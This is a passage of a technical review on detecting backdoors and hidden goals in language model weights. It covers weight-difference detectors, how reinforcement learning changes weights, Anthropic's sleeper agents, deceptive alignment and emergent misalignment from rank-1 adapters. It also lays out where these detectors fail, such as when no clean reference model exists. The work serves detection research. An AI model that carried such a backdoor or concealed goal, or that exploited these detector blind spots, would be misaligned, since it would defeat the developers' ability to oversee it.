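For a company that updates its own model, the previous version is a better reference than a public base. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, use it to learn how much harmless updates normally change an image classifier. Their "spectra" are histograms of a layer's activations on clean images, not singular values.

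Their detector, MIST, first simulates harmless updates. It splits the original training data in half, trains a model on one half, fine-tunes it on the other, and repeats this for 15 different splits. For each class, it measures the distance between the histograms before and after fine-tuning. A real update gives one such distance per class, which together form a list x. MIST flags the update if

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) > τ

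Here μ is the average list from the harmless updates, and Σ describes how the distances vary together. The threshold τ is meant to pass 99.9% of harmless updates.

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet18 models, using four image data sets and eight attacks. Its distances separated backdoored from clean updates with an average AUROC of 0.95, and the lowest was 0.74, for one attack on photographs of faces. With the fixed threshold, accuracy was also 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the best of three detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger. MIST flagged none of the 40 clean models and missed about one in ten backdoored ones.

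MIST was then tested after one more clean update, without recalculating the normal range. Accuracy fell to 0.89. MIST missed slightly fewer backdoored models than before, but it flagged six of the 40 clean ones, or 15%, instead of the intended 0.1%. This was the only test with more than one update, so there is no evidence yet of how fast false alarms would accumulate over a long series. Recalculating the range would help, but it requires trusted new data, and training 15 pairs of models would be extremely expensive for a large language model.

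### An unknown or missing base

To test what happens without the base, Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights W of the five PPO models instead of ΔW. These models come from a contest described in *Competition Report* (2024).

| Trigger | Completions flagged with the base | Completions flagged without it |
|---|---|---|
| "GalatheaOrnata" | 99.0% | 7.4% |
| A string of random characters | 100% | 100% |
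| "SpyL4bb" | 100% | 45.1% |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 100% | 43.1% |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 100% | 100% |

The comparison favors the version without the base, because its false-alarm rate was about 10% instead of below 1%. Flagging 10% of inputs at random would catch about 10% of the triggers, so the result for "GalatheaOrnata" is no better than chance. The researchers suspect that directions left over from the model's random starting weights add noise. The strongest directions of W come mostly from pretraining, so the two perfect scores suggest that a trigger can stand out along directions that the backdoor did not create.

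Some contestants managed without the base by comparing the poisoned models with one another, since all five started from the same model. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in training, so their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) should move further than most. The contestants therefore looked for tokens whose embeddings in one model differed strongly from those in all the others. This narrowed down the candidate tokens, but it can't work when training leaves the embeddings frozen, as LoRA usually does.

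An inspector may also try to identify an undeclared base. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that models from the same series have similar singular values. The singular-value curves for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B nearly coincide once each is divided by its largest value, while those for Llama 3.1 8B clearly differ. Comparing these values can point to the right family but not necessarily to the exact model.

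Using the wrong model from a family as the base may not produce an obvious error. The difference between Altaf's two unrelated OLMo models was about as concentrated as a genuine update, so an inspector who relied on concentration to confirm the choice of base could unknowingly analyse a meaningless ΔW.

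## What reinforcement learning changes in the weights

Most of the updates discussed so far came from training a model to imitate written examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The resulting weight changes are highly concentrated in some respects, even though a run can last thousands of steps and cover many tasks. But this concentration seems to depend more on the training method and the starting model than on what the model learned.

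### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models from before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5–96.0% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. Their results for reinforcement learning include:

| Model | Algorithm | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
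| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers' rewards. PRIME also rewards intermediate steps. The two highest figures come from DPO and KTO, which many researchers would not count as reinforcement learning because both methods use a fixed set of judged answers.

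The average rank of the update was above 99% of the maximum in all four models whose rank the researchers measured, including the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. The updates were also spread evenly across matrices, with the main exception of the normalization layers, which rescale activations and hardly changed. By these measures, the updates are sparse but neither low-rank nor localized.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. If the training text is close to what the model would have written, little has to change. When they used supervised training to fine-tune a Qwen model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar text left less than 8% unchanged. A penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference, with 69.8% unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. On this account, training on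 familiar text produces sparse updates regardless of what the reward was for.

### Training only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether a model needs the other weights to learn the task:

1. Train a model in the usual way and list the weights that changed.
2. Return to the starting model and freeze every weight that is not on the list.
3. Repeat the training with the same data and settings.

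The second run did slightly better than the first. With DPO, it averaged 41.9% on five tests, compared with 40.3% for the first run. With PRIME, it solved 72.2% of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8%. At a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights in the two finished models matched for DPO and 90.5% matched for PRIME. At a tolerance of 0.0001, all of them matched.

The experiment's setup guarantees most of this agreement, because about 80% of the weights end a PRIME run unchanged and the second run freezes them. The 9.5% that disagree are nearly half of the roughly 20% that the second run could change. The looser tolerance is also easy to meet, because any weight that neither run changed by more than 0.00005 passes automatically.

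The experiment shows that the model can learn the task without changing the frozen weights. But the researchers did not try an equally large random selection of weights, so the task may not require the particular ones on the list.

### Rounding in bfloat16

The share of unchanged weights depends on what counts as a change. Under a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure, counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value stayed exactly the same. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer, for example against a known solution. RLVR left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

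The share of weights counted as unchanged in a single model can depend heavily on the measure. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77.4% of weights in DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, are unchanged under the fixed tolerance, compared with 53.8% under the stricter measure.

Training can change a weight without changing its stored bf16 value, because the training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight and rounds it to bf16 to run the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) examined five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters during GRPO training. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same.

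The reason is that rounding to bf16 hides any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. Just above 0.5, for example, the available values are about 0.004 apart. A weight of 0.5 therefore has to rise by about 0.002 before it rounds to the next value. Adam, the usual optimizer, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, which was 3 × 10⁻⁶ in these runs. The number of steps needed is

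(0.5 / 256) / (3 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 650

and all of them have to push in the same direction. The runs lasted only 400 steps, so a weight of 0.5 would normally have looked untouched even if every step had pushed it upwards. A weight of 0.01 needs only about 13 steps. The weights that visibly change are therefore disproportionately small ones.

If rounding hides the changes, larger steps should reveal them. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Reinforcement learning rarely uses such high rates, however. Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so at the rates that work, rounding hides most individual steps.

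Longer training makes sparsity a less reliable sign of reinforcement learning, because small changes in the precise copy accumulate. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for more than 3,000 steps on mixed tasks, had only 38% of its weights unchanged. The ranges for the two kinds of training also overlap. Wu and colleagues list a supervised mathematics model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement-learning model with 46.5%, both under the fixed tolerance.

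Rounding can also turn a low-rank change into a full-rank one. In this invented example, training adds 0.001 to every weight of a 3×3 matrix:

```
Starting weights     Precise change           Change after rounding
0.1  0.9  0.9        0.001  0.001  0.001      0.001  0      0
0.9  0.1  0.9        0.001  0.001  0.001      0      0.001  0
0.9  0.9  0.1        0.001  0.001  0.001      0      0      0.001
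```

Before rounding, the change has rank 1 and no zero entries. After rounding, only the small weights on the diagonal have changed, so the update has rank 3 and six of its nine entries are zero. The nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured in released models is therefore compatible with a change that had much lower rank before rounding.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding makes the updates look sparse but does not determine where the changes appear. They describe the process as three "gates", called the KL anchor, model geometry and precision.

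The KL anchor limits the size of each step. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case the model's distributions over answers before and after the step. Reinforcement learning mostly reweights answers that the model already gives, and many algorithms also restrict how far their probabilities can shift at once. If the divergence in one small step is at most K, then approximately

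‖ΔW‖F ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is a lower bound on how sensitive the answers are to the weights. Cutting K to a quarter halves the largest possible step. The limit applies to one step at a time, so a long run can still move the weights further.

Model geometry is meant to explain where the steps go. A pretrained matrix W₀ has some strong singular directions, and changing these would disrupt much of what the model does. Zhu and colleagues argue that a limited step therefore tends to go elsewhere. They support this with two standard results about small changes to a matrix. No singular value of W₀ can shift by more than σ₁(ΔW), the largest singular value of the update. The space spanned by the k strongest directions can rotate by at most an angle Θ, where

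sin Θ ≤ σ₁(ΔW) / γₖ

and γₖ is the gap between the k-th singular value of W₀ and the next one. If σ₁(ΔW) is 0.01 and the gap is 0.1, the angle is at most about 6°.

These results hold for every small update, including one from gentle supervised fine-tuning. They guarantee that such an update disturbs the strong directions only slightly, but not that it avoids them. The geometry gate therefore needs experimental evidence.

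Precision is the rounding effect, which hides the smallest changes and makes the remaining pattern look sparse.

To test the geometry gate, Zhu and colleagues identified "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of W₀. Visible changes fell on principal weights less often than expected by chance, and on small weights more often than expected. But principal weights tend to be large, so rounding could produce much of this pattern even if training pushed on all weights equally.

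Freezing weights gives more direct evidence. When the researchers trained all the weights in the linear layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 57.4% on four mathematics tests. Training only the non-principal half gave 55.4%, and training only the principal half gave 53.8%. Small weights again did well, with an average of 56.7% when only the smallest 59% were trained. Rounding may also contribute to these differences, since large weights are slower to change in the copy that generates the answers.

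In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the attention matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the layers compute. They rotated the coordinates inside the attention heads of both layers and reordered the heads in one. After reinforcement learning, the positions of the weights that changed in these two layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance. The overlap remained high in the other layers.

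The researchers conclude that the geometry of the pretrained weights causes the pattern. But rotation also changes which individual weights are large and which are small, so rounding could explain the result equally well. Reordering the heads would move the changed positions even if training treated every head as before. The experiment does show that the positions depend on how the starting model happens to store its computation.

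### Similar positions, different updates

The clearest evidence about which weights change comes from comparing separate runs. Zhu and colleagues compared five models produced from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model by different reinforcement-learning runs. The runs used several algorithms and different data, including mathematics, programming and a broad mixture. For each pair of runs, the researchers calculated what share of the weights changed in at least one run had changed in both. In the layer they examined, this share averaged 0.55–0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37–0.47 expected if the changed weights in each run had been distributed at random.

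The overlap is therefore only modestly above chance, and the overlap expected by chance is already high because each run changed between 46% and 64% of the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found something similar with their own measure. In two DPO runs that differed only in random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that changed in a DPO run also changed in a PRIME run, compared with 23% by chance.

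Which weights change may depend more on the starting model than on what the training teaches it. If a mathematics run and a programming run change many of the same positions, a run that taught something harmful might change them too. A detector that relied on location could then recognize reinforcement learning on a particular base model but fail to tell a harmful run from a harmless one. None of the runs taught anything harmful, so they do not test this directly.

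Separate runs can still change the weights at those positions very differently. Wu and colleagues measured the layer-by-layer cosine similarity between the updates from separate runs for one pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models and one pair of 7-billion-parameter models. Nearly all the similarities were close to zero, even though all four models had trained on mathematics.

Both results can hold because two runs can change mostly the same weights without making similar updates. For example, the updates (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) change the same four weights, but their cosine similarity is zero because the two agreements cancel the two disagreements.

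The updates' values, unlike their positions, could therefore carry information about a particular run. But an inspector could not identify a skill just by comparing a whole suspect update with a known one, since the updates from even two mathematics runs look unrelated. The updates might still share a component too small to affect their overall similarity. Wu and colleagues did not compare the leading directions separately, and other work suggests that those directions have an outsized effect.

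### Rank-1 dominance

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested how much of a model's improvement they could reproduce with a single direction per matrix:

1. Subtract the starting model's weights and compute the singular value decomposition of each update.
2. Keep only the leading term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
3. Scale it up until its norm equals that of the whole update.
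4. Add the result to the starting model and test it.

The reconstructed models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. Cai and colleagues call this rank-1 dominance.

The figure is a ratio of accuracies, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the gain. Suppose training raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, and the reconstructed model scores 79.2%. The ratio of the two final scores is 99%, but the leading directions recovered 29.2 of the 30 points gained, or 97%. If accuracy had started at 70%, the same final scores would mean that they recovered only 92% of the gain.

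The third step matters more because it amplifies the leading term. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, this term made up 19.3% of the update's norm, so scaling it to match the full norm makes it about five times as strong as it was in the trained model. Accuracy was highest at about 0.7 times the full scaling, still well above the original strength. The experiment shows that one direction per matrix is enough when amplified, but not that this direction produces nearly all the improvement in the trained model itself.

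When Cai and colleagues tested other directions one at a time, several with large singular values also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the leading one. The contributions of different directions therefore overlap, so 99% for one direction doesn't leave only 1% for the rest.

The leading direction also changed predictably. Cai and colleagues extrapolated its later changes from early checkpoints, fitting the prediction to accuracy on one mathematics test. For a DAPO run that was 40% complete, this raised the average score on six tests from 46.3% to 53.3%, close to the finished model's 53.4%.

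A rank-1 update may be enough partly because the starting model can already do much of the reasoning. When the rank-1 model wrote only the first 20 tokens of a solution and the starting model wrote the rest, the score came close to that of the fully trained model. Much of the improvement apparently comes from starting the solution better.

### Comparison with supervised training

Cai and colleagues report that rank-1 dominance does not occur after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the leading term's share of the norm and the reconstructed model's accuracy on mathematics problems relative to the fully trained model's.

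| Training | Average update norm | Leading term's share of the norm | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |

The contrast in accuracy is probably exaggerated. The supervised update was about a thousand times larger than the DAPO update, and the scaling step concentrates all of that size in one direction per matrix. The relative accuracy of 2.5% suggests that the scaled update broke the model. The same base model solved 57–70% of the test problems after a tenth of its reinforcement learning, so its untrained accuracy was probably far above 2.5%. A fairer comparison would use supervised updates about as large as the DAPO updates, or choose the best scaling for each kind of training.

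### What the other directions do

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examined the effect of removing the rest of the update. In the updates they plotted, one large singular value was followed by many smaller, slowly decreasing ones, which together held almost all of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values).

In one experiment, Ye and colleagues interrupted GRPO training every ten steps and replaced the whole accumulated update with its leading term. The model then earned lower rewards on its training problems than a normally trained one, but it was only slightly less accurate on new problems. They conclude that much of the discarded part of the update fits the training problems without improving general reasoning.

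They also made the replacement once, after training, and tested abilities outside mathematics. Scores usually fell. The next table gives the results for one model and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be its starting model.

| Model | Following instructions | General knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.7% | 74.6% | 78.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 74.3% | 77.4% |
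| With leading directions only | 74.6% | 71.2% | 73.2% |

Ye and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the other directions preserve the model's general abilities. But if removing them were the only change, the model should have performed roughly as well as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it started from. It scored about 3 to 5 points lower on all three tests. The amplified leading directions may therefore have caused the damage, and the other directions may have been compensating for a weaker version of the same effect. Testing the leading directions at their original strength would help distinguish these explanations.

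In one model, by contrast, the safety score rose from 45.2% to 66.1% when only the leading directions remained. That model had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, so its update did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

Ye and colleagues suggest that rank-1 dominance arises because the gradient from a single token is a rank-one matrix. The gradient formula from Zhao and colleagues shows that single-token gradients are also rank-one in supervised fine-tuning, so this property cannot explain a difference between the two kinds of training. A sum of rank-one matrices can have any rank, so rank-1 dominance would also require the tokens' gradients to point in similar directions.

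### Low-rank LoRA in reinforcement learning

If one direction per matrix is enough after training, a model might also be able to learn with only one. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which the company Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. In supervised training on large amounts of code, however, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA lagged behind full training even at rank 256.

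Ye and colleagues note that the report explains this with information theory. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per answer, so 100,000 graded answers provide at most 100,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a single 4096 × 4096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, which take up 131,072 bits in bf16. The comparison is rough because training can't use all of an adapter's storage, but it suggests that reinforcement learning needs little capacity. A written solution can provide far more information because the model has to predict every token.

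Zhu and colleagues offer another explanation, that full reinforcement learning makes small changes outside the strong directions of W₀, which a low-rank adapter can approximate. They tested this with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions of W₀. In 200-step runs at ranks 8, 32 and 64, PiSSA did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. This fits their explanation, but short runs on mathematics cannot show how low-rank adapters would perform in long training on many tasks.

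The LoRA results also don't show that full training finds a low-rank solution. Ye and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter with GRPO and compared it with the leading term of a full update. The overall cosine similarity was close to zero in every layer, though the output directions matched better than the input directions. Many low-rank changes may improve reasoning, and different training methods may produce different ones.

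### Rank, energy and function

Much of the apparent contradiction between "nearly full rank" and "one direction is enough" disappears once one separates three quantities:

| Quantity | How researchers measured it | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank | Number of non-zero singular values | Over 99% of the maximum (Mukherjee and colleagues) |
| Share of energy | Square of the leading term's share of the norm | About 4% for DAPO, from the norms in Cai and colleagues |
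| Share of function | Relative accuracy with only the leading term, amplified | About 99% on reasoning tests (Cai and colleagues) |

A single matrix can have all three properties. For example, a hypothetical 1,000 × 1,000 update with one singular value of 6.2 and 999 singular values of 1 has rank 1,000. Its leading direction is more than six times as strong as any other, but holds only 3.7% of the energy (6.2² / (6.2² + 999)). The stable rank is about 27, compared with roughly 250 for random noise of the same size, so the update is still much more concentrated than noise.

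How much a direction in the update affects the model's behavior depends on the model's activations as well as the direction's singular value. If the activations have a large component along the input direction v₁, and later layers respond strongly to the output direction u₁, the leading term can have a large effect on the model's answers even if it holds little of the update's energy. The remaining directions can hold most of the energy and still have very little effect on the model's performance in mathematics.

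A strong leading direction is also consistent with Zhu and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning avoids "principal" directions. Cai and colleagues rank the directions of the update ΔW, while Zhu and colleagues rank those of the starting matrix W₀, and the strongest direction of ΔW can be weak in W₀.

Reinforcement learning can therefore concentrate its changes enough to leave a trace, which a detector could look for in the leading directions of ΔW. WeightWatch flagged nearly all triggered completions from models that had learned their backdoors through PPO. But a dominant direction is not evidence of a backdoor, since ordinary mathematics training with DAPO also produces one. A detector that relied only on sparsity or a dominant direction would tend to flag reinforcement learning in general.

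### Remaining disagreements

The cause of the sparsity remains unsettled. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize training on familiar text, Zhu and colleagues the geometry of the starting model, and Miahi and Belilovsky the combination of rounding and small learning rates. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe about 70% of the weights in a PRIME run as untouched throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with gradients that are non-zero for 99% of weights at each step. Those weights probably did change in the higher-precision copy, but by too little to show after rounding.

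Differences in learning rate complicate many comparisons with supervised fine-tuning. In the runs that Cai and colleagues trained themselves, the rate was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. Training the same model both ways, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and saving the 32-bit weights would show how much of the difference comes from the reward.

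Most of these runs involve mathematics or programming, so it is also unclear how far the findings extend to other tasks. Cai and colleagues trained one model to play a simple form of poker. With only its leading directions, the model won 62% of games, compared with 65% for the full model. Zhu and colleagues found that singular values barely changed in models trained for web research, online shopping and simulated household tasks, but they did not test whether one direction was enough to reproduce those skills.

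None of these experiments trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. In mathematics, the reward strengthens reasoning the starting model can often already do, which may be why a small change at the start of an answer is enough. A goal the starting model lacks, or one affecting behaviour in many unrelated situations, might need more directions.

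## Goals formed over pretraining and the missing clean model

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually starts from a finished model, and the difference between that model's weights and the poisoned model's weights contains whatever the attacker added. A model that acquired a goal gradually, over pretraining and later stages, would have no clean version to compare against. The lack of a clean model may matter more for detection than whether the goal takes up many directions in the weights or only a few.

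### The missing-reference argument

The argument that such a goal would leave no comparable trace has four steps:

1. Weight-based detectors compare a suspect model with a reference. This may be the clean base model, a benign twin trained on the same task, or a population of models labelled clean or backdoored.
2. A goal that forms over the whole of training has no such reference. Nobody can point to a trained version of the model that certainly lacks it, or to a twin that differs only in lacking it.
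3. The random numbers that the weights hold before training certainly lack the goal. But subtracting them from the final weights gives an update that contains everything the model has learned.
4. Within that update, no separate component need mark the goal.

These methods depend on a reference, though not entirely. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the base model, Khilar uses six clean fine-tunes, and PEFTGuard learns from labelled adapters. WeightWatch worked on some models without the base model, but much less reliably. Szablewski and colleagues found that tools that read activations also generally needed a reference model for their strongest results, and they warn that many frontier models have no natural one.

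The point about random starting weights is true by definition. Subtracting them gives

ΔW(total) = W(final) − W(random)

Judging by Shiromani's measurements, most of this update would come from pretraining.

To call one part of this update "the goal", an inspector would need a second model:

G = W(final) − W(same training, but without the goal)

Training that second model requires knowing which examples or rewards produced the goal. Even with that knowledge, G would contain more than the goal, because a small change early in training can alter much of what follows. Wu and colleagues found that updates from separate mathematics runs were nearly perpendicular, so two models can learn similar skills through very different weight changes.

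The claim that no trained model can serve as a reference is weaker. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the model from earlier in training, and one saved before the goal formed would be a clean reference. But it is hard to know which checkpoints were saved before then.

The last step is the weakest, because its conclusion is only that a separate component is not guaranteed. A goal could develop slowly and still end up in a compact, recognisable form.

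### Deceptive alignment without an attacker

ARC treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor. The deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored one, and the trigger is any clue that the model is no longer in training. The unmodified model corresponds to a "robustly aligned" model, which behaves well with or without such clues.

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the original model exists and an inspector may be able to download it. Most weight-based detectors need such a clean model, but there is none in deceptive alignment, because ordinary training produces the deceptive model directly and nobody trains a robustly aligned counterpart.

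ARC concludes that, in the worst case, it is computationally infeasible to determine from the weights alone whether a model is deceptively aligned. But it points out that developers can also observe the whole training process, which may make detection feasible.

This reply from ARC is about detection at run time, when a defender judges whether a particular input is triggering the deceptive behaviour. The reply doesn't establish that training history would help someone who only inspects weights. The worst case may also be far from the typical one. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic backdoor in its proof, but adds that trained networks are already largely opaque to researchers.

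### The two threat models of "Sleeper Agents"

Anthropic's sleeper agents are the best-known attempt to study deceptive alignment with a planted backdoor. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that built them, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that they represent two different threats.

In model poisoning, someone tampers with the training data or secretly fine-tunes the model so that it misbehaves in particular circumstances. In deceptive instrumental alignment, the model behaves well in training for an ulterior purpose. The researchers represented poisoning by training models only on the backdoored behaviour. To represent deceptive alignment, they also trained models on written reasoning about how to fool the training process and act differently after deployment.

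The backdoor survived safety training in the largest models. The deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in those models but easier to remove from the smallest ones. Hubinger favors the explanation that small models lack the capacity to keep track of the extra reasoning, so training removes it.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that such a model might resemble an actor, whose motives differ from the character's. Hubinger largely agreed. The models were first trained to follow instructions, and he suspects that they still do, having absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive policy.

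Hubinger responds that the bad behaviour still results from reasoning about how to fool training. When the researchers edited the written reasoning, the model followed the edited version rather than the year in the prompt. Researchers can therefore test whether safety training removes that step in the reasoning. Hubinger accepts that results from model organisms, like those from mice, may not transfer, but he values having something concrete to study.

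Hubinger concedes that this defence is weaker for interpretability, where it matters exactly how the behaviour got into the model. A search for traces in the weights depends on that even more directly. Sleeper agents therefore help test whether safety training can remove a deceptive policy, but they are poor evidence of what trace naturally arising deception would leave in the weights.

### Broad misalignment from a rank-1 update

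Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that training on narrow bad advice can cause, is evidence against a simple contrast between compact backdoors and diffuse goals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites Turner et al. (2025) and Soligo et al. (2025) as showing that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause this misbehaviour.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice with a single rank-1 adapter. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model grade the answers for alignment and coherence. Coherent but badly misaligned answers became much more common soon after training began.

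A rank-1 adapter has the same rank as a ROME edit of a single fact, yet here it affected answers that had nothing to do with finance, and it needed no trigger. The rank of an update is therefore a poor guide to how broadly it changes behaviour.

Rao and colleagues also tested whether the path of the weights during training reveals when the misalignment appears. At each step t, they compared the adapter's weights v with those from five steps earlier and five steps later:

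cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

The result is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp turn around the time the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues found a similar spike near step 200 of the first round of bad advice. They found no spike in the next round, when good advice made the model behave well again, or when they returned to bad advice. A sudden turn in the weights therefore does not reliably show that the model's behaviour has changed.

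Models with emergent misalignment give openly malicious answers to ordinary questions, and nothing suggests that they behave well in training to protect a plan, as a deceptively aligned model would. They show that a compact update can change a model's broad disposition, but not that a deceptive goal would arise from such an update.

### Selecting a disposition the model already has

One explanation for these broad effects is that the small update may only have to select a character the model learned in pretraining, rather than build a new one. Pretraining text contains many villains, manipulators and cynics, and a model has to represent how they behave to predict that text well.

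The rank-1 case shows how this could work. As with narrow training in general, a single strong direction can shift the model's activations by nearly the same amount for every token. If later layers already respond to that shift by producing a malicious character's speech, one direction is enough. This account is idealised, and real adapters may do something more complicated.

Steering experiments test the idea by adding a chosen direction to the activations without changing the weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for suitable directions in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training a sparse autoencoder on part of the model's pretraining data. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many features, each with its own direction.

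They then found the features that became more active after training on bad advice. Adding one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open-weight models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. About a fifth of the features selected by meaning caused misalignment when added, while randomly chosen features almost never did. The amount by which fine-tuning increased a feature's activity did not predict how strongly steering with that feature affected behaviour.

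To find where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. The documents were only a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data, but the result fits the idea that the character comes from pretraining.

However, fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The selecting step therefore seems to depend on the form or wording of the training examples as well as their subject.

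Reinforcement learning provides further evidence. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad advice, it became misaligned more broadly. Since a reward carries much less information than a written example, they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. As a rough illustration, choosing one of 1,000 existing characters takes about ten bits (log₂ 1,000), while describing a new one would take far more.

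If training only selects a character, the selection should be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues needed 200 harmless examples to suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. But such quick recoveries can be misleading. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to be enough, partly because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones.

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) tested whether the necessary ingredients are present before a model learns to be an assistant. The paper trained adapters on bad advice using Qwen3-14B-Base, the version before post-training, and then added them to the post-trained model, a method it calls grafting. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to harmless questions.

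| Bad advice | Adapter trained on the post-trained model | Grafted adapter, normal strength | Grafted adapter, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 15.0% | 0.13% | 15.8% (3 times) |
| Financial | 17.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% (2.5 times) |

Nutter and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains what it needs to generalise from narrow bad advice to broad misalignment. This goes a little too far, because the misaligned answers came from a post-trained model, which may have contributed to the generalisation. The results do show that an adapter can learn the relevant change without being attached to the post-trained model.

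The grafted adapters also illustrate why a weight-based detector can't judge an update's effect from its size alone, since the effect depends on the weights the update is added to. On financial advice, the norm of the adapter's B matrix was 1.66 for grafting and 1.57 for ordinary training. At normal strength, the model gave no misaligned answers with the grafted adapter and 17% misaligned answers with the ordinary one.

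In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give another reason to look at the starting model. They could use a model's activations on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so broadly, and none of this proves that selection is the whole explanation.

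If it is even partly right, "clean" is an ambiguous description of a base model. A base model may behave well and still contain most of what a later update would use to make it behave badly. Subtracting the base model's weights from the updated model's would reveal the update that selects the disposition to behave badly, but would remove the disposition itself, since both models share it.

### What saved checkpoints offer

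A developer who has saved checkpoints W₀, W₁, …, Wₙ can divide the total update into intervals:

Wₙ − W₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (Wₙ − Wₙ₋₁)

Saved checkpoints are most useful for finding a goal that formed suddenly. Suppose, ignoring the directions of weight changes, that a goal accounts for 1 unit of change out of 100, and that the developer saved checkpoints at 100 equal intervals. If the goal formed within a single interval, it makes up about half of that interval's update (1 unit beside 0.99 units of other learning). If it grew at the same pace as everything else, it makes up 1% of each update, the same share as in training overall. Checkpoints are therefore least useful for finding the gradual growth that the missing-reference argument assumes.

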